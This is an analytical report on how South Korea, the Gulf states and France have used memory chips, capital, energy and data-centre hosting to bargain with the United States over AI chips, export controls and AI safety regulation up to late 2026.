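Solidigm executives met Commerce officials nearly ten times after late August, according to AsiaOne's *SK Hynix's New York chip plans hit snag over US restrictions* (2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick attended a meeting at which officials seemed eager to get the factory. SK Hynix argued that it only wanted to fill an existing empty cleanroom. But Jeffrey Kessler, who was in charge of export controls, still opposed sending more American tools to China for upgrades or expansion. On 4 December Solidigm dropped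 the New York plan, according to The Korea Times' *SK hynix drops $45 bil.-plus New York chip factory, sources say* (2026), and the licences still had not been granted.

An offer of at least $45 billion failed to change one licensing decision, even though the administration badly wanted chip factories. The timing was poor because the scandal around Nvidia's chief executive had made Washington more suspicious of any technology going to China. A weaker flash market also contributed to Solidigm's decision. The episode is little guide to what the company could get in exchange for HBM, since it was offering investment rather than scarce memory.

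### What Seoul got on tariffs

South Korea's clearest gain is a promise about chip tariffs. In a joint fact sheet of November 2025, the United States said that its tariff terms for South Korean chips would be no less favourable than those in any later agreement covering at least as much chip trade, which in practice meant a deal with Taiwan. The wider agreement capped most tariffs on South Korean goods at 15 percent. In return, South Korea promised to invest $350 billion in the United States and not to discriminate against American companies in its rules for digital services.

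Stan (2026) points out in *South Korea confirms chip investment talks with US as tariff threat grows* that the chip promise amounts to parity with competitors, not exemption. Making memory was not necessary to get such a promise, since the European Union makes very little and still obtained a 15 percent ceiling on chip tariffs in its 2025 deal.

The value of parity depends on Taiwan's terms. A Taiwanese company building an American plant can import up to 2.5 times the plant's planned capacity duty-free during construction, and 1.5 times its capacity afterwards. South Korea's industry minister, Kim Jung-kwan, said in September 2026 that a similar arrangement was possible, but the terms were still open (Kwon, 2026). Samsung is building two foundry plants in Texas. SK Hynix's $4 billion plant in Indiana will package HBM but won't make the memory chips, so it is unclear how many duty-free imports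 it would qualify for.

In March the US Trade Representative (USTR) opened an investigation into South Korean industrial policy, one of a set announced in its *Initiation of Section 301 Investigations* (2026). In November USTR concluded that state support was creating excess capacity, with chips as a prime example. It proposed duties of 15 percent on South Korean goods, rising to 25 percent if talks failed.

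USTR complained in its notice that two Korean companies held more than 70 percent of the DRAM market, according to *Samsung, SK caught in US chip tariff crossfire* (Lee 2026). TrendForce put their share at 66.5 percent in the third quarter. ETNews reported that the proposed duties would not apply to chips, because a separate law on national security tariffs already covers them. Cars are also exempt, so the cost would fall on other exporters. In early December President Trump threatened tariffs of up to 300 percent, depending on the industry, on companies that did not build in the United States.

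President Lee Jae Myung answered the charge of overcapacity by saying that chips were in short supply, according to *South Korea Pushes Back as US Threatens 25% Tariffs Over Chip Buildout* (Faisal, 2026). This was a good answer, and the closest a South Korean leader came in that dispute to publicly using the shortage as leverage. He made only an argument about the market and did not suggest that supplies might depend on the outcome. Officials may have been blunter in private. *Korea stands by industrial policy after US tariff proposal* (Jie, 2026) reports that his government also said it planned no drastic change to its industrial policy.

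### Nvidia chips and Korean models

Making scarce memory chips could also help a country get scarce processors. In October 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met President Lee and pledged 260,000 of the company's latest processors to South Korea by 2030. Samsung, SK and Hyundai were each to get up to 50,000, Naver 60,000 and the government about 50,000. Draudt-Véjares and Lee (2026), in *Governing AI in the Shadow of Giants*, a Carnegie Endowment article, treat the pledge as an example of government support for the partnership between Nvidia and its Korean memory suppliers.

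If all the chips Nvidia pledged to South Korea were Blackwells running today, they would need 520 to 625 megawatts and make up 3 to 4 percent of the world's AI compute. But the buyers will pay for them, so the pledge is a sale rather than a concession. In the same year, Nvidia also promised large deliveries in Saudi Arabia and Britain, neither of which makes high-bandwidth memory (HBM). South Korea's memory production may have given it higher priority for Nvidia's chips, but the pledge alone is not enough to show this.

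According to The Diplomat (2025), South Korea's idea of sovereign AI is to have capability at every step, from chips and power to data centres and AI services. In 2025 the government set aside 1.46 trillion won (about $1 billion) to buy some 13,000 advanced processors, which it placed with Korean cloud companies. For 2026 President Lee proposed 10.1 trillion won of AI spending, three times the previous year's amount. A five-year, 150-trillion-won growth fund, financed partly with private money, also covers AI, chips and other industries.

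The best-known part of the programme is a state competition to build a Korean foundation model, a large general-purpose model that others can adapt. Entrants must design and train it from scratch. The government chose five teams in August 2025 and gave them computing power and data. In January 2026 it eliminated NC AI, a game company's subsidiary. More surprisingly, it also eliminated Naver, which had led the Korean push for sovereign AI. Naver had used an image-processing component from Qwen, a model family made by China's Alibaba. LG, SK Telecom and the start-up Upstage advanced.

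Ha Jung-woo, the new standing vice chairman of the president's AI strategy council, said in August 2026 that the project needed a review to see whether it could still narrow the gap with the leading models. He also warned that American controls on access to such models could return at any time (Nam 2026, *New AI policy chief warns of export control risks*). He proposed building more at home. Electricity may limit that, since more than half of the state power company's grid projects are behind schedule, mostly because of slow permits (Draudt-Véjares and Lee).

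### The AI Framework Act

South Korea has its own safety rules for AI developers under the AI Framework Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026. Companies must tell people when a product uses generative AI and label what the AI produces. Operators of "high-impact" systems, in fields such as health care, energy, hiring and lending, must manage risks, keep a person in charge and explain results as far as the technology allows.

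The duties for large models apply above 10^26 operations of training computation, which would take 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 processors about a month. The developer must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life, set up a system for monitoring and responding to safety incidents, and report the results to the science ministry. The law does not require government testing or approval before release. The ministry's rules add conditions about how advanced and risky the model is, and officials indicated in January that no existing model met them all, which would mean the safety duties initially applied to no developer.

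The Act applies to conduct abroad that affects users or the market in South Korea. A foreign provider without a Korean office must appoint a local representative if it has global revenue above 1 trillion won, AI service revenue above 10 billion won, or a million daily users in South Korea.

Enforcement has barely begun. The maximum fine is 30 million won, about $22,000, and the ministry promised not to impose fines for at least a year, until late January 2027 at the earliest. Six months in, companies still disputed what counts as high-impact, according to the Korean business newspaper Edaily (2026). In November a lawyer quoted by ZDNet Korea (2026) said the law left unclear who owed which duties and lacked adequate procedures for assigning blame and compensating victims when an AI system acts on its own and causes harm.

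An American developer can easily afford the fine, so whether it complies depends mostly on how much it values its reputation and its Korean customers. Seoul's control over memory chips does not help it enforce the Act. Seoul has also promised not to discriminate against American digital companies, which gives Washington grounds to object if Seoul enforces the Act more strictly.

### Tran's case for delay and hedging

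*Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran, 2026) gives a more hopeful account of South Korea's position. Ha-Chi Tran, of the London School of Economics, notes that nobody, including the developers, can fully explain how advanced models reach their outputs, so regulators rely on audits, certificates and disclosure. Rival powers can't verify each other's models either, so capable countries in between can gain influence by running trusted institutions or by delaying a choice of side. She calls these countries "technological swing states".

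Tran describes Singapore as aligning selectively with different partners, India as mediating between competing norms, and South Korea as delaying and hedging. South Korea is an American ally, but more than half of its chip exports went to China in 2024. In her account, each power therefore has to worry that coercing Seoul would push it towards the other. Her main evidence is the permissions for the Korean factories in China, which gave Samsung and SK Hynix time to rearrange their investments.

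The permissions were valuable for the three years they lasted, but Tran's account stops in mid-2025, when the Trump administration was only signalling that it might revoke them. It revoked them within months, and by late 2026 it was refusing to let SK Hynix expand even in exchange for a factory in New York. These decisions suggest that Washington did not fear driving Seoul towards Beijing.

Tran's other examples are weaker. She writes that Seoul responded to the 2025 threats partly by securing top-tier status under the AI Diffusion Rule. That rule predates the threats, and the Trump administration soon abandoned it. The rule gave the same status to 17 other partners, including Ireland and New Zealand, which have no company comparable to Samsung. The AI Framework Act also predates the threats. With no fines and apparently no model under its strictest duties, it has had little chance to earn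 the credibility abroad that she expects.

The theory also has a gap. The difficulty of explaining AI models might make a trusted auditor influential, but it has nothing to do with why Washington let SK Hynix import etching tools. South Korea's bargaining position came from its factories and memory chips. Tran acknowledges that her strategies can overlap and that a central position does not lead directly to leverage. South Korea may yet mediate on AI safety, and it hosted the 2024 Seoul summit, where leading developers made voluntary safety commitments. However, hosting a summit is not a form of hedging, and Britain had already hosted one.

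Draudt-Véjares and Lee argue that Seoul has aligned heavily with the United States while keeping its economic ties to China, and is trying to make itself essential to the American AI industry in the hope of "potential future bargaining power". They reject the idea that it is being deliberately ambiguous, and the record fits their view better, since South Korea signed a technology agreement with Washington in October 2025 and was an early member of Pax Silica. But being essential may not bring influence. CSIS's *Export Nation or Ecosystem Power* argues that a country needs to control standards, interfaces or platforms to gain strategic leverage, and that one which only exports excellent products earns a return without it. SK Hynix, with its 80 percent margin and its empty cleanroom in Dalian, is a fair illustration. Draudt-Véjares and Lee also warn that if the United States pulls back from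 the region after South Korea has committed itself fully, Seoul could be left without a reliable partner.

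## Gulf states' energy and capital

The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia have offered money, electricity and land, and the Emirates in particular has received much more in return than SK Hynix did for its planned New York factory. Neither country makes advanced chips, and both want hundreds of thousands of American AI accelerators, for their own use and to sell computing power abroad as they reduce their dependence on oil. This account covers events up to early December 2026.

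### Microsoft's deal with G42

Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and its president's brother, controls G42, the Abu Dhabi company central to the country's AI plans. For years G42 used Huawei equipment and owned shares in Chinese technology companies, and American officials worried that it might pass US technology to China. In November 2023 the United States began requiring licences to send advanced AI chips to the Gulf states, partly to stop them reaching China indirectly.

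In April 2024 Microsoft paid $1.5 billion for a minority stake in G42, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined the board. The Biden administration took a close part in the negotiations. G42 accepted three main conditions:

- It would take Huawei and other Chinese equipment out of its systems. It said it had already sold its Chinese shares.
- It would run its AI services on Microsoft's cloud, which left an American company in charge of the chips.
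- It signed a binding security agreement that the companies had worked out with both governments. If G42 broke the terms, Microsoft could seek damages through arbitration in London.

G42 gave up its Chinese suppliers before the chips arrived, and they came slowly. Microsoft said in November 2025 that its shipments to the Emirates under Biden-era licences were equivalent to 21,500 A100s, a chip Nvidia introduced in 2020. That is about 7,000 H100s by processing power.

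### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025 the Biden administration tried to replace case-by-case decisions with quotas. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, the United States and 18 close partners could buy chips almost freely, while China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes could buy practically none. Most other countries, including the two Gulf states and some NATO members such as Poland, fell in between. They could obtain chips in three main ways:

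- Each country had a quota of about 50,000 H100-equivalents for 2025 to 2027, which it could double by signing a technology security agreement with Washington.
- A local company that passed an American security review could buy up to about 320,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2027, outside the quota.
- The largest American cloud companies could build there under a general approval, if they kept at least half their AI compute in the United States and put no more than 7 percent in any one of these countries.

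A gigawatt can power about a million H100-equivalents, so the chips allowed under the basic quota would have used about 50 megawatts, and those allowed to a reviewed company about a third of a gigawatt. The Emirates would have needed American cloud companies for anything larger.

The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025, the day Trump arrived in the Gulf, that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. Companies would have had to start complying two days later. Poland gained more from the withdrawal than the Emirates and Saudi Arabia did, because it no longer needed licences. The two Gulf states were freed from the quotas but still had to apply for a licence for every large shipment. BIS kept enforcing the older licence requirement for countries on its lists for national security, missile technology and arms embargoes, as it explains in the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable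 Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), and both Gulf states were on the missile technology list.

BIS also kept enforcing the licence requirement on advanced chips for companies headquartered in China, wherever they operate, as Wise explains in *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements*. Exporting these chips to a Chinese company's data centre in the Gulf would therefore require a licence.

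### The agreements of May 2025

Saudi Arabia launched Humain, a state-backed AI company, just before Trump's visit, and Nvidia and AMD both announced large sales to it. On 15 May Trump and the Emirati president unveiled plans for a 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi. The two governments had agreed a technology framework, and G42 would lead a group of American partners in building the first gigawatt, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). The first gigawatt became Stargate UAE, named after the data-centre venture that OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank run in the United States.

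Under a preliminary agreement, the Emirates might import up to 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, with a fifth going to G42 and the rest to American companies, Reuters reported at the time. Each shipment still needed a licence. The first licences came in October 2025, for American companies' projects in the Emirates. G42 had to wait until 19 November, when the Commerce Department authorised sales of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips to both G42 and Humain. Earlier that day, Humain had said it planned to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips, according to *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk* (Hancock, 2026).

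### The July 2026 exemption

On 10 July 2026 BIS stopped requiring licences for AI chips going to a list of approved recipients in the Emirates. The list has three parts:

- Emirati government agencies, including the armed forces, but not state-owned companies.
- G42 and its cloud company, Core42.
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries.

The final recipient of the chips and every end user must be on the list. Other companies can apply, and the commerce secretary must decide within 30 days after consulting the secretary of state and the national security adviser. BIS also promised to "favorably review" licence applications involving MGX, an Emirati state-backed investment company.

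The UAE joined a group of countries, mostly NATO members and other allies, that can also buy many military and dual-use goods without individual licences. *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) reports that it is the only member of the group outside the international export-control regimes. *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (Egan, Leiter and colleagues, 2026) notes that approved companies will also have fewer compulsory filings when they invest in American businesses.

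G42 and Core42 received temporary approval, which expires on 6 April 2027 unless they successfully reapply or become "U.S. companies", a phrase the U.S. Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did not define. Within days, the Wall Street Journal reported that G42, the Emirates' leading AI company, was considering selling shares to American investors, according to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan (2026). G42 may have to reduce its Emirati ownership to keep its access.

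### What exists so far

| | Abu Dhabi campus | Humain, Saudi Arabia |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity planned | 5 GW, of which Stargate UAE is 1 GW | More than 6 GW |
| Capacity running | First 200 MW still awaited in mid-November 2026 | An AMD system of undisclosed size |
| Nvidia chips licensed | Up to 35,000 for G42 in November 2025; no licence needed since July 2026 | Up to 35,000 in November 2025 |
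| Owner | G42 leads, with American partners | Public Investment Fund, with the oil company Aramco |
| Operator | OpenAI and Oracle, for Stargate UAE | Humain |
| Expected users | OpenAI, the Emirati government and businesses | Nebius, xAI and an unnamed American company |

Licences only permit a sale, and neither G42 nor Humain seems to have published a count of the chips it has received. If G42's licence was for 35,000 chips of its own, those chips would need 70 to 84 megawatts, less than half the power of the campus's first phase. The rest of the phase depended on chips for G42's American partners.

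OpenAI had still not signed a lease in September, although officials had boasted that it would eventually take a fifth of the complex, according to The Wall Street Journal's *The Gulf's AI nightmare came courtesy of an Iranian drone* (2026). On 17 November, a press release on IT Business Net, *Abu Dhabi's 1 GW AI Campus Needs More Power* (2026), still described the first 200 megawatts as due "this year". Electricity may also become a problem, even though the country promotes its spare power. At full size, the campus could use as much as a quarter of current Emirati demand, according to Zanon's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026).

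Humain's AMD systems went live by the end of August and serve customers inside and outside Saudi Arabia, according to a company announcement (TradeArabia, *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN expand Saudi AI infrastructure*). Most of its planned 6 gigawatts is much further off. In October, Humain announced 27,000 more Nvidia chips using up to 84 megawatts, with large-scale installation from mid-2027. An unnamed American customer will take 50 of those megawatts (The National, *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan*, 2026). Nebius, a cloud company based in Amsterdam, is the first customer for another Humain campus at Neom, on the Red Sea (Arab News, *Nebius becomes Humain's first customer for AI giga campus at Neom*, 2026).

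Humain's borrowing is a better guide to its pace than its announcements. In November a Saudi state infrastructure fund agreed to lend it up to $667 million. The larger loan, $373 million, pays for grid connections for up to a gigawatt, and the other pays for chips that use only about 25 megawatts, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026). Building the grid first makes sense when connections take longer than chip deliveries, but these loans fund connections for up to forty times as much power as the chips they fund would use.

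### The Iran war

The United States and Israel began striking Iran in February 2026, and Iran retaliated against Gulf states that host American forces. In March its attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the Emirates and one in Bahrain. In July Iran claimed to have destroyed Amazon's main hub in Bahrain with cruise missiles (TechSpot, *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain*). In mid-September Amazon still could not restore its Bahrain facility or one of its zones in the Emirates, and customers had to move their work to other regions (Hindustan Times, *Amazon's AWS unable to restore Bahrain cloud facility, one UAE data zone*, 2026).

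These were ordinary cloud centres, but Iran's armed forces also threatened Stargate UAE. In April they released a video with a map of its supposed location. Two people confirmed to Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and has come under attack.

The Emirates is revising its plans in response to Iranian attacks, six people told Reuters (*UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, The Straits Times, 2026). The project will probably become a network of sites around the country instead of one campus of 26 square kilometres. Officials are considering air defences, underground halls and, for the most sensitive data, sites inside mountains. The first gigawatt should go ahead at its current site, with extra protection. G42 said work was progressing as planned, and Humain also says it is on schedule, according to the Saudi newspaper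 Al-Eqtisadiah.

Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026) blames Washington for making data centres targets, arguing that it turned them into a "loyalty test" for Gulf governments and then used them for military purposes. That may partly explain Iran's choice of targets, though Iran also attacked other sites linked to the United States. Either way, countries that host American computing hardware have taken on a risk that countries selling lithography tools do not have.

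The war with Iran has weakened the Emirates' bargaining position by making the country less attractive to companies spending tens of billions of dollars on a site, but strengthened it by making the Emirati government more valuable to Washington. When BIS announced the July exemption, it mentioned the Emirates' "key role" in the campaign against Iran.

### What each side conceded

The Emirates made its clearest concession on China. G42 dropped its Chinese suppliers, and the government agreed to cut AI ties with the country. In May 2025 the Emirates also promised to align its national security rules with American ones and to build or finance data centres in the United States at least as large as those at home. It had already announced $1.4 trillion of investment in the United States over ten years. Saudi Arabia promised $600 billion in May 2025 and raised the figure to almost $1 trillion that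 November. G42 and Humain accepted American security and reporting requirements in return for their November licences. Governments often count existing plans in investment totals, so these figures are probably the least reliable part of the bargain.

The United States gradually gave the Gulf states access to its best chips, then gave the Emirates much wider access in a single step, with an exemption in July. Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline*, find it unclear what Washington got in return for the exemption. BIS's explanation supports them, because it cited over $1 trillion of Emirati investment in the United States, military cooperation and earlier agreements, all of which Washington had before it changed the rule. Talal Al Kaissi, Core42's chief executive, defended the exemption as good for AI security (Combs, *US decision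 to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*, 2026).

Critics suspect that private interests influenced the Commerce Department. Senator Elizabeth Warren said that the Emirati royal behind G42 and MGX had secretly bought 49 percent of World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company linked to the Trump family. MGX also used the company's digital currency for a $2 billion investment in the crypto exchange Binance, according to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026). This doesn't prove that the dealings influenced the department. If they did, the Emirates' success would be weak evidence of what energy and capital can achieve.

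### Host or licensor

The best-known case for the host is Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026), which describes the Emirates as having aligned with the United States "from a position of strength". It argues that the country gave up technological independence but used its capital, energy and location to win investment and access to advanced models. Events fit this reading fairly well. In January 2025 the Emirates faced a chip quota worth about 50 megawatts, and 18 months later its government could buy AI chips without asking permission. Its money also gives it influence with companies that lobby in Washington. *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (Lee, 2026) reports that OpenAI signed agreements in Abu Dhabi on energy, investment and public services in 2026, while Gulf funds discussed joining a financing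 round of $20 billion to $30 billion.

The case that the licensor holds the leverage starts with how quickly AI chips age. World computing capacity is growing so fast that a campus cut off from new chips would lose about 70 percent of its share within a year. A host that seized the machines would have a valuable asset only briefly, and would need American software and spare parts to keep it running. AGSI's *A Gulf-European Pathway to Middle Power AI* explains that American conditions also restrict the Gulf's choice of customers. The July exemption does not override American rules on end users, so BIS's November rule on computing for Chinese companies probably applies to G42 as well. Even Chatham House warns that a junior partner has "limited room for manoeuvre" if the larger power changes its priorities.

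The attacks on Amazon's Gulf sites provide some evidence of how replaceable a host is. When the sites went down, Amazon told customers to use other regions, which was disruptive but possible. A multi-gigawatt site running a leading developer's models would be harder to replace, especially while American grids are short of capacity. No American developer yet depended on the Abu Dhabi campus in this way, because OpenAI had not signed a lease.

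Saudi Arabia, like the Emirates, has cheap energy, land and a huge state fund, and it has promised large investments, but the Emirates got the July exemption and Saudi Arabia did not. Electricity does not explain the difference, and BIS did not cite it. The explanation is probably some combination of the Emirates' earlier break with Chinese suppliers, what BIS described as their more visible help in the war, and their closer business ties to the president's family.

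The exemption weakens one of Washington's tools, the review of individual licences. Officials used to argue over each licence for G42, partly because it might serve Chinese customers, and a former Commerce Department official told Reuters that there would now be no room for that debate. But Washington can withdraw G42's exemption, which also has an expiry date. The Gulf states have also started to spread their risks by investing in data centres abroad. In September the Emirates announced a €40 billion investment package in Germany that includes about a gigawatt of data centres, and MGX is helping to finance sites in France. These sites would not be exposed to a war in the Gulf, but they would still need American chips.

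### Chips or rules

The Emirates has secured a change to an American export rule in its own favour, which the Netherlands had not managed by early December. The change gives it an exception but no role in drafting the controls. It has signed Pax Silica but remains outside the regimes where governments agree common lists of controlled goods. Its promise to align its security rules with American ones suggests that the United States influences Emirati rules more than the Emirates influences American ones.

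The known Gulf requests concern chips, licences and investment. The Emirates has sought access to models through commercial deals with OpenAI and its partners. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, describes AI services as a possible export business, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services*. A company with that ambition has reasons to avoid disputes with its suppliers over terms.

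G42 signed voluntary safety commitments at the Seoul summit in 2024. In July 2026 it joined the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group Nvidia started, and Peng called advanced open models "essential" (Combs, *UAE's G42 joins Open Secure AI Alliance started by Nvidia*, 2026). Anyone can download and run open models, so they would also protect a customer whose access depends on American permission. In both cases G42 joined an initiative that others had started, and it did not need to host data centres to take part.

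Saudi Arabia has proposed a law that would reduce its power over the data centres it hosts. The draft Global AI Hub Law of April 2025 would let foreign governments and companies keep data in the kingdom under the laws of their own countries. This could reassure customers who worry about Saudi courts or surveillance, but it would also make it harder for Riyadh to impose safety obligations on them later.

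## France's data centres and the EU AI Act

Like the Gulf states, France can offer data-centre builders electricity and land, but it has had to seek much of the money abroad, including from Abu Dhabi. It also has a vote on the EU's AI Act, which places binding safety duties on the developers of the most capable models. This account covers events up to early December 2026.

### Nuclear power and the €109 billion

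France gets most of its electricity from nuclear plants, and its electricity consumption has fallen, so the state-owned utility EDF has surplus power. EDF's *Énergies des territoires* (2025) attributes the country's appeal for data centres to low-carbon electricity that costs less than in neighbouring countries, a reliable grid, and available land near high-voltage substations. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, the government published a list of 35 sites suitable for data centres, six of them EDF's, and President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of private investment. The Emirates pledged €30 billion to €50 billion of this for a single campus, according to Bird & Bird's *Overview of the French market and French legal framework*.

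The state mostly contributes by making data centres easier to build. It has expanded the list to 63 sites and set up a task force to help developers, according to a guide for developers from the Direction générale des Entreprises (2025), the economy ministry's business department. It has also cut the electricity tax that data centres pay. Since April 2026, a law has classed them as projects of major national interest, which lets developers bypass some planning and environmental rules, according to Lahaye (2026) in *Follow the money*.

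By the end of 2025 the government had secured nearly €90 billion of the €109 billion, according to a count by the newspaper La Tribune that Lahaye cites. But in January 2026 developers were looking for 28.6 gigawatts of power and had a site and a grid commitment for only 5.8 gigawatts, about a fifth, according to the Ministère de l'Économie's *Rencontres des Centres de données* (2026).

More promises followed in June 2026 at Choose France, Macron's annual investment summit. According to the Financial Times' *France's €110bn AI boom tests Emmanuel Macron's tech ambitions*, they came to over €110 billion and roughly 10 gigawatts, while France had 1.5 gigawatts of data centres of all kinds at the end of 2025. The Express Tribune (2026) reported that the Japanese investor SoftBank promised €45 billion for 3.1 gigawatts in northern France by 2031, and perhaps €75 billion in all. SoftBank has given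 few details of how it would pay.

Some of these plans will probably fail. In March 2026 Fluidstack, a cloud company founded in London, dropped a €10 billion, one-gigawatt project in northern France and a second site linked to the French AI developer Mistral, after winning larger contracts in the United States, according to The Energy Mag's *Fluidstack Abandons $11B France AI Data Center Projects, Pivoting to US expansion* (2026). This counts against the theory that American power shortages will push builders towards countries with electricity to sell. Brookfield, a Canadian investor, doesn't expect the first power at its northern French site until 2029. Telehouse, a Japanese operator, told the Financial Times that its €1 billion expansion was about two years late. The plans also depend heavily on Macron's office, which has helped big investors through the bureaucracy, and he cannot stand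 in the 2027 election.

### What Mistral has built

Mistral, founded in 2023, is Europe's best-known developer of general-purpose models and has begun to run its own data centres. It borrowed $830 million to equip a site at Bruyères-le-Châtel, south of Paris, with 13,800 Nvidia GB300 processors and 44 megawatts of capacity, according to Quartz. If a GB300 provides about as much compute as a GB200, the site's processors amount to roughly 33,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.2 percent of the world's AI compute.

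Sources disagree about when the site opened. w.media's *Mistral announces AI data center expansion plans, forays into industrial AI engineering* (2026) described it in late May as an existing 40-megawatt training site and reported that Mistral would add 10 megawatts at nearby Les Ulis to run models. NVIDIA, which supplies the chips, wrote in mid-2026 that Mistral was still building the 44-megawatt centre.

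The French state supports Mistral as a shareholder, through its investment bank Bpifrance, and as a customer, through another state institution, Caisse des Dépôts. Caisse des Dépôts is one of five organisations that agreed in August 2026 to buy computing power from data centres Mistral has yet to build. The others are ASML, the travel-technology company Amadeus, the consultancy Capgemini and the shipping group CMA CGM. The buyers commit for about five years and cannot leave early (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral pre-sells 1GW of compute it has not built yet*). Mistral can show these commitments to lenders as it tries to build up to a gigawatt across Europe by 2030.

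In July Microsoft also agreed to use part of Mistral's European capacity, in a deal worth several billion dollars, according to La Clé Publique's *Mistral lève 3 milliards pour sa capacité de calcul européenne* (2026). The deal helps Mistral pay for its expansion, but it also means that an American company will occupy some of the compute that France supports for the sake of independence.

### The Emirati-backed campus at Fouju

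The largest project with French state money is Campus IA, in Fouju, a village south-east of Paris. It has a planned capacity of 1.4 gigawatts and an estimated cost of €50 billion.

The Emirati investor MGX holds 70 percent of the venture, Bpifrance 25 percent, Nvidia 4 percent and Mistral 1 percent, according to company documents analysed in *MGX, the shady Emirati fund behind France's flagship sovereign data center*. An MGX executive runs it. In June 2026 the partners announced a second site and a target of up to 3 gigawatts nationwide. AGSI says Mistral will get priority access to the computing power.

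No part of the campus was running by late 2026. The authorities approved the first buildings in July and August, work was due to start in September, and the first phase was due to open in early 2028, according to *Calendrier du projet Campus IA* (2026), a page published by the local authority, Brie des Rivières et Châteaux. Mistral has reserved up to 200 megawatts, about four and a half times its capacity at Bruyères-le-Châtel. The grid operator, RTE (2026), has contracted to supply a first 240 megawatts by the end of 2027 and to reach a second stage of 700 megawatts before the end of 2029.

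Local opposition could delay this. Terra Daily's *France's data centre ambitions bump up against rural fears* reported that the regional environmental authority called the project's scale "extraordinary". Opponents have filed six legal challenges, according to Blot in *Réduire l'empreinte environnementale et climatique d'un méga centre de données*.

### What the French state controls

The French state has considerable power over where data centres go and when they open, because it issues the permits, sets the taxes, and owns EDF, whose subsidiary RTE runs the grid. It has less say over what happens inside them. At Fouju, its quarter share is too small to outvote MGX, and Mistral, a private company, gets priority access. The campus will be in France, but sovereignty over compute also depends on who controls it and who can use it.

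As in Abu Dhabi, the chips remain subject to American export rules, including the November 2026 rule on supplying compute to Chinese companies. American companies also own much of the existing capacity. According to figures Lahaye cites, Digital Realty and Equinix together run 475 megawatts, nearly a third of the 1.5 gigawatts installed in France. Ophélie Coelho, a researcher Lahaye interviewed, says the US CLOUD Act of 2018 gives American authorities access to data that American companies hold abroad. The government can still choose its own suppliers, and it recently moved the French population's health data from Microsoft to the French company Scaleway.

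France has asked investors to build in France. When the digital minister, Anne Le Hénanff, met developers in January 2026, she called their projects a victory for digital sovereignty, competitiveness and the green transition. She did not mention any American rule that hosting them might help to change. France therefore has no clear record of using data centres as leverage.

### Why ASML bought into Mistral

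In September 2025 ASML became Mistral's main shareholder by investing €1.3 billion for about 11 percent of the company, according to The Express Tribune's *Europe's most valuable AI startup secures €1.7bn with ASML as lead investor*. The stated purpose is commercial, and the two companies plan to build Mistral's models into ASML's chipmaking equipment. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, took a seat on Mistral's strategic committee. An analyst at the bank ING thought ASML would probably find it easier to develop AI products with a partner than in-house, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Mistral AI raises €1.7bil as ASML becomes its top shareholder* (2025).

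ASML's stake in Mistral links the company that controls Europe's strongest chokepoint to Europe's leading model developer. If the deal serves a political strategy, the goal is autonomy. Mistral gets a rich European shareholder and has less need to sell itself to an American company. The stake gives neither the Dutch nor the French government a new way to pressure Washington, and ASML's export licences do not depend on it.

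Mistral's ownership is also far from purely European, with Nvidia and the American venture firm Andreessen Horowitz among its shareholders. In September 2026 Samsung led a €3 billion round that valued Mistral at over €21 billion, and ASML and Bpifrance invested again, according to Tech.eu's *Mistral secures €3B Series D to push sovereign AI* (2026). The other lead investors included the Scaleup Europe Fund, which the European Commission set up with about €5 billion so that large technology companies would not have to raise money abroad, according to The Next Web's *Mistral raises €3bn at a €21bn valuation*.

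### The November 2023 paper

Mistral mattered to AI rules well before it had data centres. The Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, mainly to regulate uses of AI according to their risk. After ChatGPT appeared, the European Parliament also wanted to impose duties on the developers of general-purpose models. By the autumn of 2023, negotiators were making progress on a tiered system with stricter rules for more powerful models.

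In November, France, Germany and Italy opposed statutory rules for these models in a joint paper and proposed "mandatory self-regulation" through codes of conduct in the meantime, according to Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023). They wanted the law to focus on how people use AI. They also cited the G7's Hiroshima principles, according to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*, so the voluntary process that Japan had started became an argument against binding rules in European law. Critics pointed out that nobody outside the companies would check whether they followed the codes.

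The Act that the EU adopted in 2024 differs from the paper on the main points.

| Issue | What the three governments proposed | What the Act contains |
|---|---|---|
| Duties on model developers | Codes of conduct | Binding duties, with more for the most advanced models |
| Penalties | None at first | Fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover, but only from August 2026 |
| Codes | A replacement for legal duties | A voluntary way to show compliance with legal duties |
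| Transparency | Public data sheets on each model, including bias tests and intended uses | Technical documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of training content |
| European body | Would draw up guidelines | The AI Office, which can also investigate developers |

France lost on the central issue, because the duties are binding and apply to the models themselves. Macron criticised the agreement within days of negotiators reaching it in December 2023.

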